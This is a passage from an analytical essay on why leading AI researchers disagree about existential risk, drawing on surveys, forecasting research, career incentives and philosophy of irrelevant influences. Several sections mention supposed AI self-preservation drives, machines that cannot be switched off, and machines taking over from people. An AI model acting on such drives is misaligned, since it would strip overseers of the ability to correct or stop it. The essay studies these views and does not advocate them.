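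The survey also shows how much an answer can depend on the wording. AI Impacts defined high-level machine intelligence as AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation as the point when machines could do the same for every occupation. The two sound nearly equivalent, but the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116, 69 years later. If wording can change one group's forecasts that much, some of the difference between LeCun's timeline and Hinton's may come from the questions interviewers asked them.

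*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is the most direct attempt to explain the disagreement. Severin Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS conference. The 111 who took part rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
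| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

(AGI here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.)

All three groups leaned towards thinking that advanced AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves. They differed much more about whether people could still switch the machines off. Hinton and Schmidhuber disagree on a similar point.

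The safety researchers were also more inclined to think that existing methods are on the path to AGI, so in this sample the group more alarmed about the danger was also more optimistic about current methods. We would expect this if LeCun's low opinion of language models helps to keep him calm. But Field grouped people by job rather than subfield, and the safety group was tiny. All nine of its averages match multiples of one-seventh to two decimal places, which suggests that it contained seven people. One person switching from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" would have moved an average by 0.57. Most of the group had also taken part in the Cambridge safety fellowship that supported the survey.

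Field favours the simpler explanation that many sceptics have never come across the arguments. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that agents with different goals tend to seek the same instrumental goals. Only 21% of respondents knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always just turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

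Unfamiliarity probably explains some of the scepticism, but the correlations are modest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. People who are already worried are also more likely to read about safety. Field also randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article, and their opinions hardly changed. But only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so he could have detected only a large effect, and reading a short passage is a weak substitute for knowing a literature. In any case, LeCun and Schmidhuber have been hearing these arguments for years, so ignorance of them is a poor explanation of their views.

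Recent surveys of people who work on existential risk show that estimates depend heavily on who is asked. In February 2026, 59 leaders in that community, surveyed before a summit, gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. People who thought the chance was negligible would have had little reason to attend the summit.

None of the findings described here breaks down estimates of existential risk by research program. The direct test would be to ask researchers what they work on, which idea of intelligence guides that work, and how they would answer each of the five questions. If 40% of the researchers in one program and 50% in another put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, a survey would need nearly 400 people from each program to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

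AI Impacts surveyed enough researchers to compare views on risk across a few large fields. It has published their anonymised answers, so someone may be able to make this comparison if the data show what each person works on. Even a clear difference would not show whether a program produced the view or attracted people who already held it. Researchers who switched programs would be more informative, if someone had recorded their views on risk before they switched.

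## Whether vindicated outsiders dissent more readily

Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Schmidhuber followed different research programs, but they all spent years on neural networks while most of their colleagues thought the approach was a dead end, and almost everyone later adopted it. People who have been right against the majority once may be more willing to oppose it again, which might explain why the four disagree with their peers about AI risk.

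The vindicated-contrarian hypothesis combines three claims that need different evidence. Being mocked and then proved right may have made the men more willing to disagree in public. It may also have made them more confident in what they say. And having been right about neural networks may make them more likely to be right about risk. A decade of mockery could teach someone to speak up, or to trust his own judgment too much, without making him better at predicting the future.

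### The years on the margins

LeCun described his years as an outsider in detail to Mitchell on *Machine Learning*, a podcast about the field's history. Around 1980, as an engineering student in France, he read a debate about language in which the mathematician Seymour Papert praised the perceptron, a simple learning machine from the 1950s. LeCun went to the library and found that almost nobody outside Japan still worked on such machines. By his account, a book that Papert had co-written had killed the field. LeCun's doctoral adviser did not work on neural networks but agreed to sign the papers.

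Interest in neural networks revived in the mid-1980s but faded again in the 1990s, when LeCun says they became a "topic of mockery". He thinks colleagues preferred other methods because the theory behind them was tidier, even though his own networks were already reading cheques for banks. He stopped working on neural networks for about five years and worked on image compression instead.

LeCun returned to neural networks in 2002 and joined Hinton and Bengio in trying to revive interest in them. They adopted the name "deep learning" partly because people laughed at the old one. In 2007 the organisers of NIPS, the conference now called NeurIPS, refused to host their workshop, so they held a "pirate workshop" and hundreds of people came. A few years later LeCun submitted a paper to a leading computer vision conference about a network that labelled every pixel in an image. It gave state-of-the-art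 results and ran fifty times faster than its closest rival, but all three reviews were very negative. One reviewer asked why anyone would learn features that they could design by hand. LeCun says the conference went from rejecting any paper that used neural networks in 2012 to rejecting any that didn't in 2014.

LeCun himself connects this experience to the present. He told Mitchell that it is "surprisingly difficult to snap people out of a particular way of thinking", and that researchers dismiss contrary evidence until it becomes overwhelming. He sees the same thing happening with LLMs. But the comparison is about methods, and he did not extend it to the risk of extinction.

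In a May 2026 interview with LeCun, the podcast host Jacob Effron made a similar comparison, saying that LeCun was again betting against the majority. The description of the episode, *Ep 86* (Effron, 2026), calls LeCun's view of LLMs a "contrarian thesis". SBS's *Yann LeCun Launches AMI to Challenge the LLM Paradigm with World Models* (2026) says people have long regarded him as a contrarian. These labels come from commentators, but they fit how LeCun tells his own story.

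Hinton told WNYC Studios that when he was a student in Edinburgh, neural networks and AI were "opposing camps". Asked how it felt to be the godfather of a field that had rejected him for most of his career, he said, "It's pleasing." In MIT Technology Review's *AI pioneer Geoff Hinton* (2020), the interviewer asked for his most contrarian view about the future of AI, and he replied that the problem with his contrarian views was that they became mainstream five years later. He was probably half joking, but anyone who believes this about himself has a reason to discount disagreement, since he can expect others to agree with him eventually.

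Hinton said that about deep learning, more than two years before his public warnings about extinction. In 2023 he said he was speaking out because machines might take control and everybody would lose, as in a nuclear war. He did not mention his own past, so the link between his years as an outsider and his alarm comes from commentators.

Bengio helped run the pirate workshop, but his explanation for his alarm hardly fits the hypothesis. He told Wiblin that he wants his children to have a future and to live in a democracy. He also admits that he had minimised his colleagues' warnings for years, so having been right about neural networks when the majority disagreed did not make him quick to dissent about risk.

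Schmidhuber has the strongest record of contradicting his peers, mostly about who deserves credit for deep learning. In 2015 he published a critique of a review article by Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, complaining that they cited one another and neglected earlier pioneers. The next year he interrupted a tutorial at NIPS to ask how the speaker's method differed from one he had published in the early 1990s. After Hinton won the Nobel Prize, Schmidhuber responded with an article called *A Nobel Prize for Plagiarism*.

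Schmidhuber is willing to challenge eminent people, but his campaign over credit does not explain his view of risk. He criticises LeCun as sharply as he criticises Hinton and Bengio, yet he agrees with LeCun that AI is unlikely to wipe people out. His vindication is also incomplete, because the field adopted many of the methods he worked on but, in his view, honoured the wrong people for them. He may be speaking as someone who is still fighting for recognition rather than someone who learned to trust himself after winning it.

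### One experience, two conclusions

All four men were outsiders who were later vindicated, yet two became alarmed about AI and two stayed calm. LeCun says that when he met Hinton in 1985, they agreed so closely that they could finish each other's sentences. They then spent decades arguing for neural networks. That shared history cannot explain why they now disagree about extinction risk. At most, it could make each man express more forcefully what he already believed for other reasons.

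The timing does not fit well either. For most of the field, vindication came in 2012, when Hinton's students won the ImageNet competition. Hinton and Bengio did not campaign about extinction until about ten years later. Schmidhuber was already giving blunt answers about it in 2011, although by then his group had begun to win image-recognition contests.

Michael Jordan and Stuart Russell are useful comparisons because neither had to wait decades for colleagues to accept his main line of work. Jordan attended the same 1986 summer school on neural networks as LeCun, but in the 1990s he became a leader of one of the approaches that displaced neural networks. Russell became known for his work on logic, probability and rational agents. Yet Jordan publicly dismisses superintelligence as science fiction, and Russell has warned about it for years. Two cases can't settle much, but they show that researchers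 can be outspoken about AI risk, on either side, without having been vindicated outsiders.

Fame may explain their willingness to speak better than vindication does. Jordan, Russell and the four pioneers are all eminent. A researcher with a major prize and a secure reputation, however he earned them, risks little by saying unpopular things. Vindication gave the pioneers much of their fame, so the two explanations are hard to separate. It would help to compare the pioneers with equally famous researchers who had always worked in the mainstream.

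The evidence that vindication made these researchers more confident is mixed. In The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), LeCun said of the plan to reach superintelligence by training ever better LLMs, "It's just never going to work." Someone who had watched a confident majority turn out to be wrong might talk this way. But Hinton apparently lowers his estimate of the chance of extinction to allow for experts who are less worried, which he would have no reason to do if his past had taught him to ignore the majority.

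### Which majority?

The hypothesis also works only if it is clear who the majority is. In the spring of 2023, Hinton and Bengio disagreed with many of their colleagues, but they were not alone. Rothman wrote that November that Hinton had joined many prominent technologists, including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in warning that AI might take over. By September 2026 the heads of several laboratories were calling for a slower pace, and concern about extinction was no longer an outsider's position among the people building the most powerful systems.

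Whether LeCun counts as a dissenter also depends on the question. His view is in the minority among companies betting on LLMs, but in Severin Field's small survey, academics and people in industry both leaned towards his view that existing methods will not produce AGI. If we can choose any group and any question, almost any prominent researcher can count as a dissenter, which makes the hypothesis very hard to refute. A fair test would have to specify both beforehand.

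The shifting majority is evidence against one version of the hypothesis, that these men simply enjoy opposing their peers. If they did, Hinton and Bengio should have become less comfortable with their warnings as powerful people began to agree with them, but they kept giving the same warnings. LeCun likewise said that LLMs were not enough before and after that view became unpopular. All three seem to follow their own arguments, whether or not other people accept them.

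### What one big success is worth

The remaining claim is that the pioneers deserve extra trust because they were right before. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) argued that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. They supported this with a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and forecasts that economists gave to the Wall Street Journal.

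Extreme events are rare, so a forecaster who weighs all the evidence will seldom predict one. Fang said in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* that forecasters who overreact to signals predict extreme events more often. They therefore also get more of them right. Suppose that an economic boom occurs in 5 years out of 100. A careful economist predicts one boom, correctly, and misses the other four, so she is right in 96 years. A bold economist predicts 30 booms and gets three right, so anyone who remembers only the booms will think he is the better forecaster. But he also raises 27 false alarms and misses two booms, so he is right in only 71 years.

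*That guy who called the big one?* (Keohane, 2011) describes how Denrell and Fang tested this on real forecasts. They used predictions from July 2002 to July 2005 by the roughly 50 economists who answered the Journal's survey every six months. A forecast or outcome counted as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction. The economists who were better at calling extreme outcomes had worse records overall. *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) adds that the analyst who called the most unusual events, six of them, missed the true figures by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

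One of the economists, Sung Won Sohn, visited a company that could not make $250 jeans fast enough. He concluded that people must have money to spend and raised his forecasts of growth and inflation for 2005. He was right and ranked first in the survey that year, after ranking 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the previous two.

These results come from one group of economists over three years, and the 41.5% figure describes a single person. Unlike economists guessing the inflation rate, the pioneers worked on one idea for decades and produced evidence for it along the way, such as the networks that read cheques. Denrell distinguishes sprinting, where nobody wins without skill, from trading, where luck matters much more. Building a network that can read handwriting is more like sprinting, while predicting what superintelligent machines will do to people is more like trading, except that there are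 no results yet to learn from. The pioneers' success is therefore a reason to trust them about neural networks, but that reason does not carry over to AI risk.

Denrell's laboratory work also suggests that temperament, rather than vindication, could explain the pioneers' outspokenness. In Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, he says that the people who made wild predictions in the lab were risk-tolerant nonconformists. Such people might choose an unpopular field early in their careers and contradict their colleagues later, whether or not the field succeeds. LeCun, for example, chose neural networks when hardly anyone around him worked on them, so he was willing to go his own way long before he was vindicated. Testing this explanation would require finding researchers who spent their careers on unpopular ideas that failed. If they dissent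 just as readily, vindication is not the cause. Interviewers rarely seek these people out, which makes the successful outsiders look more typical than they are.

Vindication can still be worth something. Imagine 1,000 researchers who each back one long shot. Fifty of them have real insight, which gives their ideas a 10% chance of success, and the other 950 have a 1% chance. On average, 50 × 0.10 = 5 researchers with insight succeed, along with 950 × 0.01 = 9.5 who were merely lucky. The share of successful researchers who have insight is:

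5 ÷ (5 + 9.5) ≈ 34%

Success is strong evidence of insight, since it raises the share of researchers who have it from 5% to about 34%. But the other two-thirds of the vindicated researchers were lucky. If they all back a second long shot and the same insight helps, their average chance of success is 0.34 × 10% + 0.66 × 1%, or about 4%. That is almost three times the 1.45% average for the original group, but their next idea will still probably fail. If the second question needs a different kind of insight, the advantage disappears.

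The result also depends on how many attempts each person makes. Suppose the 950 researchers without insight each back ten long shots, while those with insight still back one. Each researcher without insight then has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, of succeeding at least once. About 91 of them succeed, so only about 5% of the vindicated researchers have insight, the same share as before anyone succeeded. This is close to what Denrell and Fang describe, because the people who make the most wild predictions also have the most successes.

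Two successful bold predictions can be more likely to come from insight than from luck, although Denrell says that even two are more likely to be a fluke. If everyone in the first example backs exactly two long shots, about 84% of those who succeed twice have insight. To know how much to trust a vindicated outsider, we need to know about the failures as well as the successes.

Unlike the researchers in the example, who each back a different idea, Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Schmidhuber all backed neural networks. When neural networks worked, all four were vindicated at once, along with everyone else who had stayed in the field, so we should not treat them as four people who each beat long odds separately.

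### Their other forecasts

Hinton's best-known failed prediction dates from 2016. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* that he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most, and compared them to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but has not yet looked down.

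Ten years later, the United States has about 10% more active radiologists and a shortage of them. Their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025. The Mayo Clinic has 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Hinton has since said he was talking only about analysing images, and that he now expects radiologists to work with AI.

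The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction about image analysis from his advice about training. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise and proved partly right. AI can now find many individual problems in scans, but most systems look for only one condition in one type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them for a day's work. The advice also depended on regulation, insurance and what radiologists do, and interpreting images takes up only about a third of their time. AI may have increased demand for radiologists by making scans cheaper and faster.

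Hinton's mistaken prediction about radiologists is a fair warning about how he reasons. He moved too quickly from what a network could do to what would happen to radiologists, and his argument about extinction also needs more than a claim about capability. But the mistake does not show that he always exaggerates. In 2015 he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070, and he now thinks that date was far too late.

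Bengio was on stage with Hinton in 2016, and Gans recalls that nobody there objected, but counting Bengio's silence as a forecast would be unfair. His clearest dated statement is his 2023 estimate to US senators that human-level AI was a few years or decades away. That range was a sensible way to express his uncertainty, but it is so wide that nobody will be able to call it wrong for a long time.

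Hinton, Bengio and LeCun were right that deep networks would work, but they were also wrong together about how to train them, even though this was the subject they knew best. In the late 2000s they thought that a deep network would first need training on unlabelled data, so that each layer did something useful before backpropagation adjusted the whole network. LeCun told Mitchell that this step turned out to be unnecessary. Simpler artificial neurons and a few other tricks were enough.

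LeCun has a better claim than the others to having been right against the majority a second time. Around 2016, when many researchers thought reinforcement learning was the way to build intelligent machines, he began showing a slide that compared intelligence to a cake. Learning by prediction, without labels, was most of the cake, training on correct answers was the icing, and reinforcement learning was the cherry. Companies later trained chatbots in roughly those proportions. Reinforcement learning has since become more important in models that reason at length, so he was largely right about the first chatbots but less right about later ones.

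He has also been clearly wrong, as in his 2022 claim about what even a "GPT-5000" could never learn. His next prediction to be tested is from the May 2026 interview, where he said the industry would recognise the need for a different approach by early 2027. Because this is a forecast about opinion, it would show only that companies had accepted his criticism of LLMs if it came true. He would still have to show that his own approach can reach human-level intelligence.

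Schmidhuber's boldest dated forecast will take longer to check. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), he listed turning points in human history, each about half as far from the year 2040 as the one before. If the pattern continued, the gaps between them would shrink towards zero around 2040. He acknowledged that the pattern might be an illusion, since people remember recent events in more detail than distant ones.

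## Employers, money and moral values

All four men were once right against the majority, so that experience can't explain why some are alarmed about AI and others are calm. Their employers, personal lives and moral values differ more. The same ORDER and MECHANISM tests apply to these rival explanations as to the research programs. People rarely give money as a reason for their opinions, so for money, a fair version of MECHANISM is whether the opinion serves the person's financial interest.

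### Who paid them

Geoffrey Hinton had worked at Google for ten years when he announced in May 2023 that he was leaving. In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown reports that he gave three reasons: he wanted to speak freely, he was 75, and he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with ours. He did not accuse Google of doing anything wrong. He thought competition between companies, and between the United States and China, made the technology inevitable.

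Google was paying Hinton both in 2015, when he was already pessimistic about controlling AI, and in the spring of 2023, when he changed his mind about digital intelligence. His job might explain why he waited to campaign, but it cannot explain his alarm, because it gave him a reason to be calm.

A warning that goes against the speaker's interest is usually better evidence than a reassurance that serves it. Suppose an AI company's employee has a job that pushes him towards reassurance. To use invented figures, he calls AI safe 90% of the time if it is safe and 60% of the time if it is dangerous, and otherwise he gives a warning. His reassurance is then only 1.5 times as likely if AI is safe as if it is dangerous (90% ÷ 60%), but his warning is four times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe (40% ÷ 10%). This assumes that he has some ability to tell whether AI is safe. If he has none,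 a warning against his interest shows only that he is sincere. Hinton also gave up less by leaving Google at 75 than he would have at 45.

Yann LeCun joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2013, several years before he and Anthony Zador dismissed the danger in print, so ORDER cannot rule out his employer's influence. Meta released many of its models for anyone to use and had reason to oppose rules that would restrict this, and LeCun's dismissal of the danger served that interest. He was still at Meta in January 2024, when he called the claim of existential risk "preposterous", according to TIME's *Meta’s AI Chief Yann LeCun on AGI, Open-Source, and AI Risk*.

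His view of large language models suited Meta much less. In the same interview, he said they were "not a path towards human-level intelligence", in the month that Mark Zuckerberg made general AI one of Meta's central goals. Becher (2026) explains in *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* that LeCun later left because Meta kept investing billions of dollars in language models while he wanted to build world models.

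The same opinion now helps him raise money. In February 2026 AMI Labs was discussing a $500 million investment that would value it at $3.5 billion. By April it had raised more than $1 billion, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). LeCun told the Brown audience that the industry's bet on language models reaching human-level intelligence was "complete BS". Anyone who agrees has a reason to invest in AMI. But his forecast was modest for someone raising money. He said that within five years researchers might, at best, be convinced they were on a good path to human-level AI.

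LeCun's opinion of language models stayed the same when he moved from Meta, which gained if they succeeded, to AMI, which gains if they fall short. That is good evidence that money didn't determine his opinion of them. The move is much weaker evidence about his views on extinction, because AMI also plans to release open-source tools, and both companies had reason to want a calm public and few restrictions on open models. Money may therefore have caused his calm about extinction, though nothing shows that it did.

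The backers of Yoshua Bengio's LawZero include the Gates Foundation, the Future of Life Institute and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Goldman describes the last two as existential-risk funders. LawZero opened in June 2025, two years after Bengio became alarmed, so its money cannot have caused his alarm. It could make the alarm harder to give up, since LawZero would lose much of its purpose if he decided the danger was negligible. Funders also choose people who already share their concerns, so their money can make a view more prominent without changing anybody's mind.

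Jürgen Schmidhuber co-founded an AI company, NNAISENSE, in 2014 and later took his post in Saudi Arabia. He had already given his blunt answers about risk in 2011, so neither job can explain them. By then, all four men had earned their living from AI research for many years, so their shared interest in AI's success cannot explain why only two of them stayed calm about the risk.

### The charge of regulatory capture

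LeCun has often argued that AI companies exaggerate the danger for their own benefit. One version of this argument concerns regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep out competitors. These companies can profit from such rules even when complying costs them money. If a licence cost $10 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $10 million would spend everything it had.

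In autumn 2023, Andrew Ng told the Australian Financial Review that big technology companies were "lying" about some risks. LeCun's response, which VentureBeat reported, was milder. He said some technology leaders were genuinely worried but had a superiority complex, which led them to think they could be trusted with AI and the public could not.

LeCun later became harsher about Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. The Decoder quotes him as saying that someone who fears AI but keeps building it must be "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt", unless they have a "huge superiority complex". Capacity reports that he told Axios that chief executives have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". In Paris in September 2026, he said that the warnings were partly a way for people to present themselves as ethical, and noted that Open Philanthropy had helped to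 fund Anthropic (Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, "les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine"* (2026)).

These accusations are hard to reconcile. De Agostini reports that LeCun, in an October 2026 interview with Fortune, called the claim that AI could kill everyone the worst marketing campaign imaginable. If he is right, the claim is harder to explain as an attempt to promote a product. Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo*, an Argentine opinion column, notes that he called Amodei "honest" as well as deluded and crazy. Regulatory capture remains a concern, because an honest person's warnings can still lead to rules that favour his company. That is a reason to examine the rules, but it does not settle whether the warnings are true.

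Amodei has denied that Anthropic engages in "safety theater". Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that the company's safety work makes the "incredible amount of commercial pressure" on it even harder to bear. His denial is weak evidence, since a chief executive would probably say the same even if the charge were true.

Regulatory capture may explain why some executives repeat the warnings about AI, but it does not explain why Hinton and Bengio give them. Hinton pointed out in 2023 that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, and Bengio was a university professor. That October, they and 22 colleagues proposed that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, which would have cost the largest laboratories a great deal.

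LeCun also has a commercial interest in what regulators do. The Perfil column points out that he is a competitor as well as a "godfather" of AI. Anyone who distrusts Amodei's warnings because of his business has the same reason to distrust LeCun's reassurances.

### Bengio's account of himself

Bengio gave his most detailed account of his own motives in August 2023, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He begins by correcting a BBC headline claiming he felt "lost" over his life's work. He had instead said that it was emotionally hard to question the work he had built his identity around.

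He had known the arguments for years. He read Stuart Russell's book on controlling AI, *Human Compatible*, before it came out in 2019, and understood intellectually why a machine's goals might differ from people's. But he still thought AI research was on a good path, and he writes that he kept feeling good about his work by "somehow looking the other way".

The post gives a technical reason for his earlier calm as well as a psychological one. The systems in his laboratory were so much less capable than people that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures first, and he took a month or two to accept how good it was. Because he was already working on the deliberate reasoning it still lacked, he shortened his estimate for human-level AI from decades or centuries to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

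This August 2023 account gives his research a larger role than his open letter of October 2026 does, which attributes his earlier calm to motivated reasoning. The earlier account is probably more reliable about what changed his mind, because he wrote it within months of the change. In it, he credits Hinton's talk in Cambridge that May with explaining why the speed at which computers share knowledge would soon make human-level machines superhuman. When both men make this argument, we should therefore not count it as two independent judgments.

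Bengio also wrote about his grandson, who was then 20 months old. He said he could not rationally reject the possibility of catastrophe, or ignore his empathy for the child and everyone else it might harm. But the boy was born about eleven months before ChatGPT's release, and Bengio became alarmed after it. Bengio had also been a father for many years. Love for his family therefore does not explain why the danger came to seem close, though it may explain why he stopped ignoring it once it did.

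Bengio's wish to think well of his work inclined him not to worry about AI risk. TIME quotes him comparing his change of mind to learning that you have been building a bomb when you thought you were doing good. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he writes that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". His change of mind in 2023 therefore went against his interest, as Hinton's did. His interests are less clear-cut today, because he has since built a new public role around the danger and a possible remedy.

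Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all had the same reason to protect their life's work, yet only LeCun stayed calm. Pride in that work might have delayed alarm in all three, but something else must explain why their views later diverged. Bengio asks people on both sides, himself included, to look for such biases in their own thinking. That is better than attributing them to opponents, whose feelings we can only guess at.

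### Machine successors

In his August 2023 post, Bengio describes a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard. Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10% and thought the conservative course was to play it down. Szilard thought the conservative course was to assume it would happen and take precautions. They could have agreed on the 10% and still disagreed about what to do, because Fermi was trying to avoid overclaiming and Szilard was trying to avoid harm. Much of the dispute about AI has this form, and when it concerns machine successors, people may also disagree about which outcomes would be harmful.

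Hinton and Schmidhuber have described similar futures. Brown quotes Hinton as saying that humanity may be "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence", and that people have discovered how to make immortal beings but cannot be immortal themselves. Schmidhuber welcomes the arrival of such machines as a new stage in the history of the universe, whereas Hinton says that if AI took over, "it will be bad for all of us".

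Bengio also fears that machines able to improve themselves would be a new and more intelligent species, according to Obsolete, a podcast about AI. People have driven hundreds of species to extinction, mostly by accident, and he thinks we could be next. LeCun avoids the question of successors because he expects people to remain in charge.

Suppose two people agree completely about what will happen if people build superhuman machines, but value the outcomes differently:

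| Outcome | Chance | Value to Anna | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| People stay in charge | 30% | 100 | 10 |
| Machines take over and people survive | 50% | 20 | 100 |
| Machines take over and people die out | 20% | 0 | 90 |

Anna would refuse to build the machines, because building them has an expected value for her of 0.3 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 40, while not building them would certainly keep people in charge, which she values at 100. Ben would build them, because building them has an expected value for him of 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 100 + 0.2 × 90 = 71, compared with 10 for not building them. Anna and Ben have no factual disagreement that an experiment could settle.

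Research can still matter indirectly. If it showed that machines have no experiences, Ben might care much less about a galaxy full of them. But we can't tell from how a network learns whether it feels anything, and none of the four researchers designed his program to answer that question.

Schmidhuber's program comes closest to supporting a moral view. His theory treats art, humour and science as ways of finding new patterns, so someone who accepts it might think that curious machines would carry on much of what is best in human life. But Bengio could accept the theory and still want his grandson to live, because a theory of why people enjoy discovery cannot show that discovery is all that matters, or that it makes no difference who is left to enjoy it.

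Moral values also explain little about why Hinton and Bengio changed their views in spring 2023. They already cared about humanity, and new beliefs about machines made them afraid for it. Values may explain more about Schmidhuber, whose teenage ambition to build an AI cleverer than himself came before both his research and his welcome for machine successors.

### What a belief's origin does to its credibility

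Showing that a belief came from someone's career, family or values does not refute it. LeCun could have adopted a convenient opinion that is also true. But the origin of a belief can be a reason to trust it less, and philosophers have tried to say when.

The usual example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept a distinction between statements true because of their meaning alone, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements that depend on how the world is. Harvard students tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen realised that he would probably have rejected it too if he had gone to Harvard.

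In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) calls an influence irrelevant if it affected a belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. The same influence can be relevant to one belief and irrelevant to another. LeCun's years of trying to predict video gave him evidence that video is hard to predict, because he would have had more success if it were easy. Those years gave him very little evidence that guardrails will control a superintelligent planner. A salary from Meta would encourage him to say that AI is safe whether or not it is, so it gives no evidence about video prediction or guardrails.

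Not every irrelevant influence is a reason to change your mind. Vavova imagines an experiment in which you read some data and become convinced that pets help chronically ill elderly people. The experimenters then tell you that they used hidden images to make half the participants misread the data, but won't say which half. You now have a 50% chance of being in the misled group. You can't argue that you must be in the other group because pets do help, since that assumes what is in doubt. Vavova's rule is that you should lower your confidence to the extent that you have good reason, independent of the disputed belief and the arguments for it, to think you are mistaken.

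Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, makes a different distinction. He compares one version of Cohen's case to a pilot flying so high that a lack of oxygen may be impairing her judgment without her noticing. Even if she has calculated her fuel correctly, she should trust the result less, because she may have broken her own rules of reasoning. Oxford might similarly have made Cohen too generous to arguments his teachers liked. But Elga thinks Cohen would have no special reason for doubt if Oxford had instead taught him different standards and he applied them perfectly.

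A research program might make a researcher too easily satisfied with arguments that use its ideas, in which case he should be more cautious, like the pilot. Or it might teach him a standard for judging evidence. LeCun thinks it premature to worry about making a machine safe before anyone has a design for it, while Bengio wants to know that a machine is safe before people build it. Both could follow their standards faithfully and reach different conclusions from the same evidence. On Elga's account, learning that their careers gave them these standards should not by itself make either man less confident.

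This seems too lenient when the subject is superintelligent machines. In *Luck, Rationality, and Explanation*, Schechter replies to Elga that we should also want an explanation of why our standards lead us to the truth. He contrasts believing that a benevolent God gave you the correct standards with believing that God chose your standards by flipping coins. The second belief is much more troubling, even if you have followed your standards perfectly in both cases. Experience can explain why LeCun would be reliable about video, since he learned from experiments when he was wrong. We have no similar explanation for why anyone's judgment about controlling superintelligence would be reliable. Bengio points out in his August 2023 post that nobody has dealt with machines more intelligent than people, so there are no statistics on what is safe.

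However, finding a bias in someone's view is not a reason to adopt the opposite view. *I can't believe I'm stupid* (Egan and Elga 2005) distinguishes unreliable judgment, which tracks the truth poorly, from anti-reliable judgment, which tends to be wrong. Unreliable judgment calls for less confidence. Even someone who learned that his judgment was anti-reliable should suspend judgment rather than settle on the opposite belief, because he would have to distrust that belief too. If Meta's interests influenced LeCun, his calm is weaker evidence that AI is safe, but it is not evidence that AI is dangerous.

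Yarandi (2023) describes "gray cases", in which learning that something irrelevant influenced a belief is worrying but does not justify giving up the belief. He argues that it can still give the person a reason to address the worry. Bengio did this when he wrote out the arguments about catastrophic risk and invited discussion. LeCun could do it by asking critics such as Steven Byrnes to specify failures that LeCun's guardrails would have to prevent, and then testing whether the guardrails prevent them.
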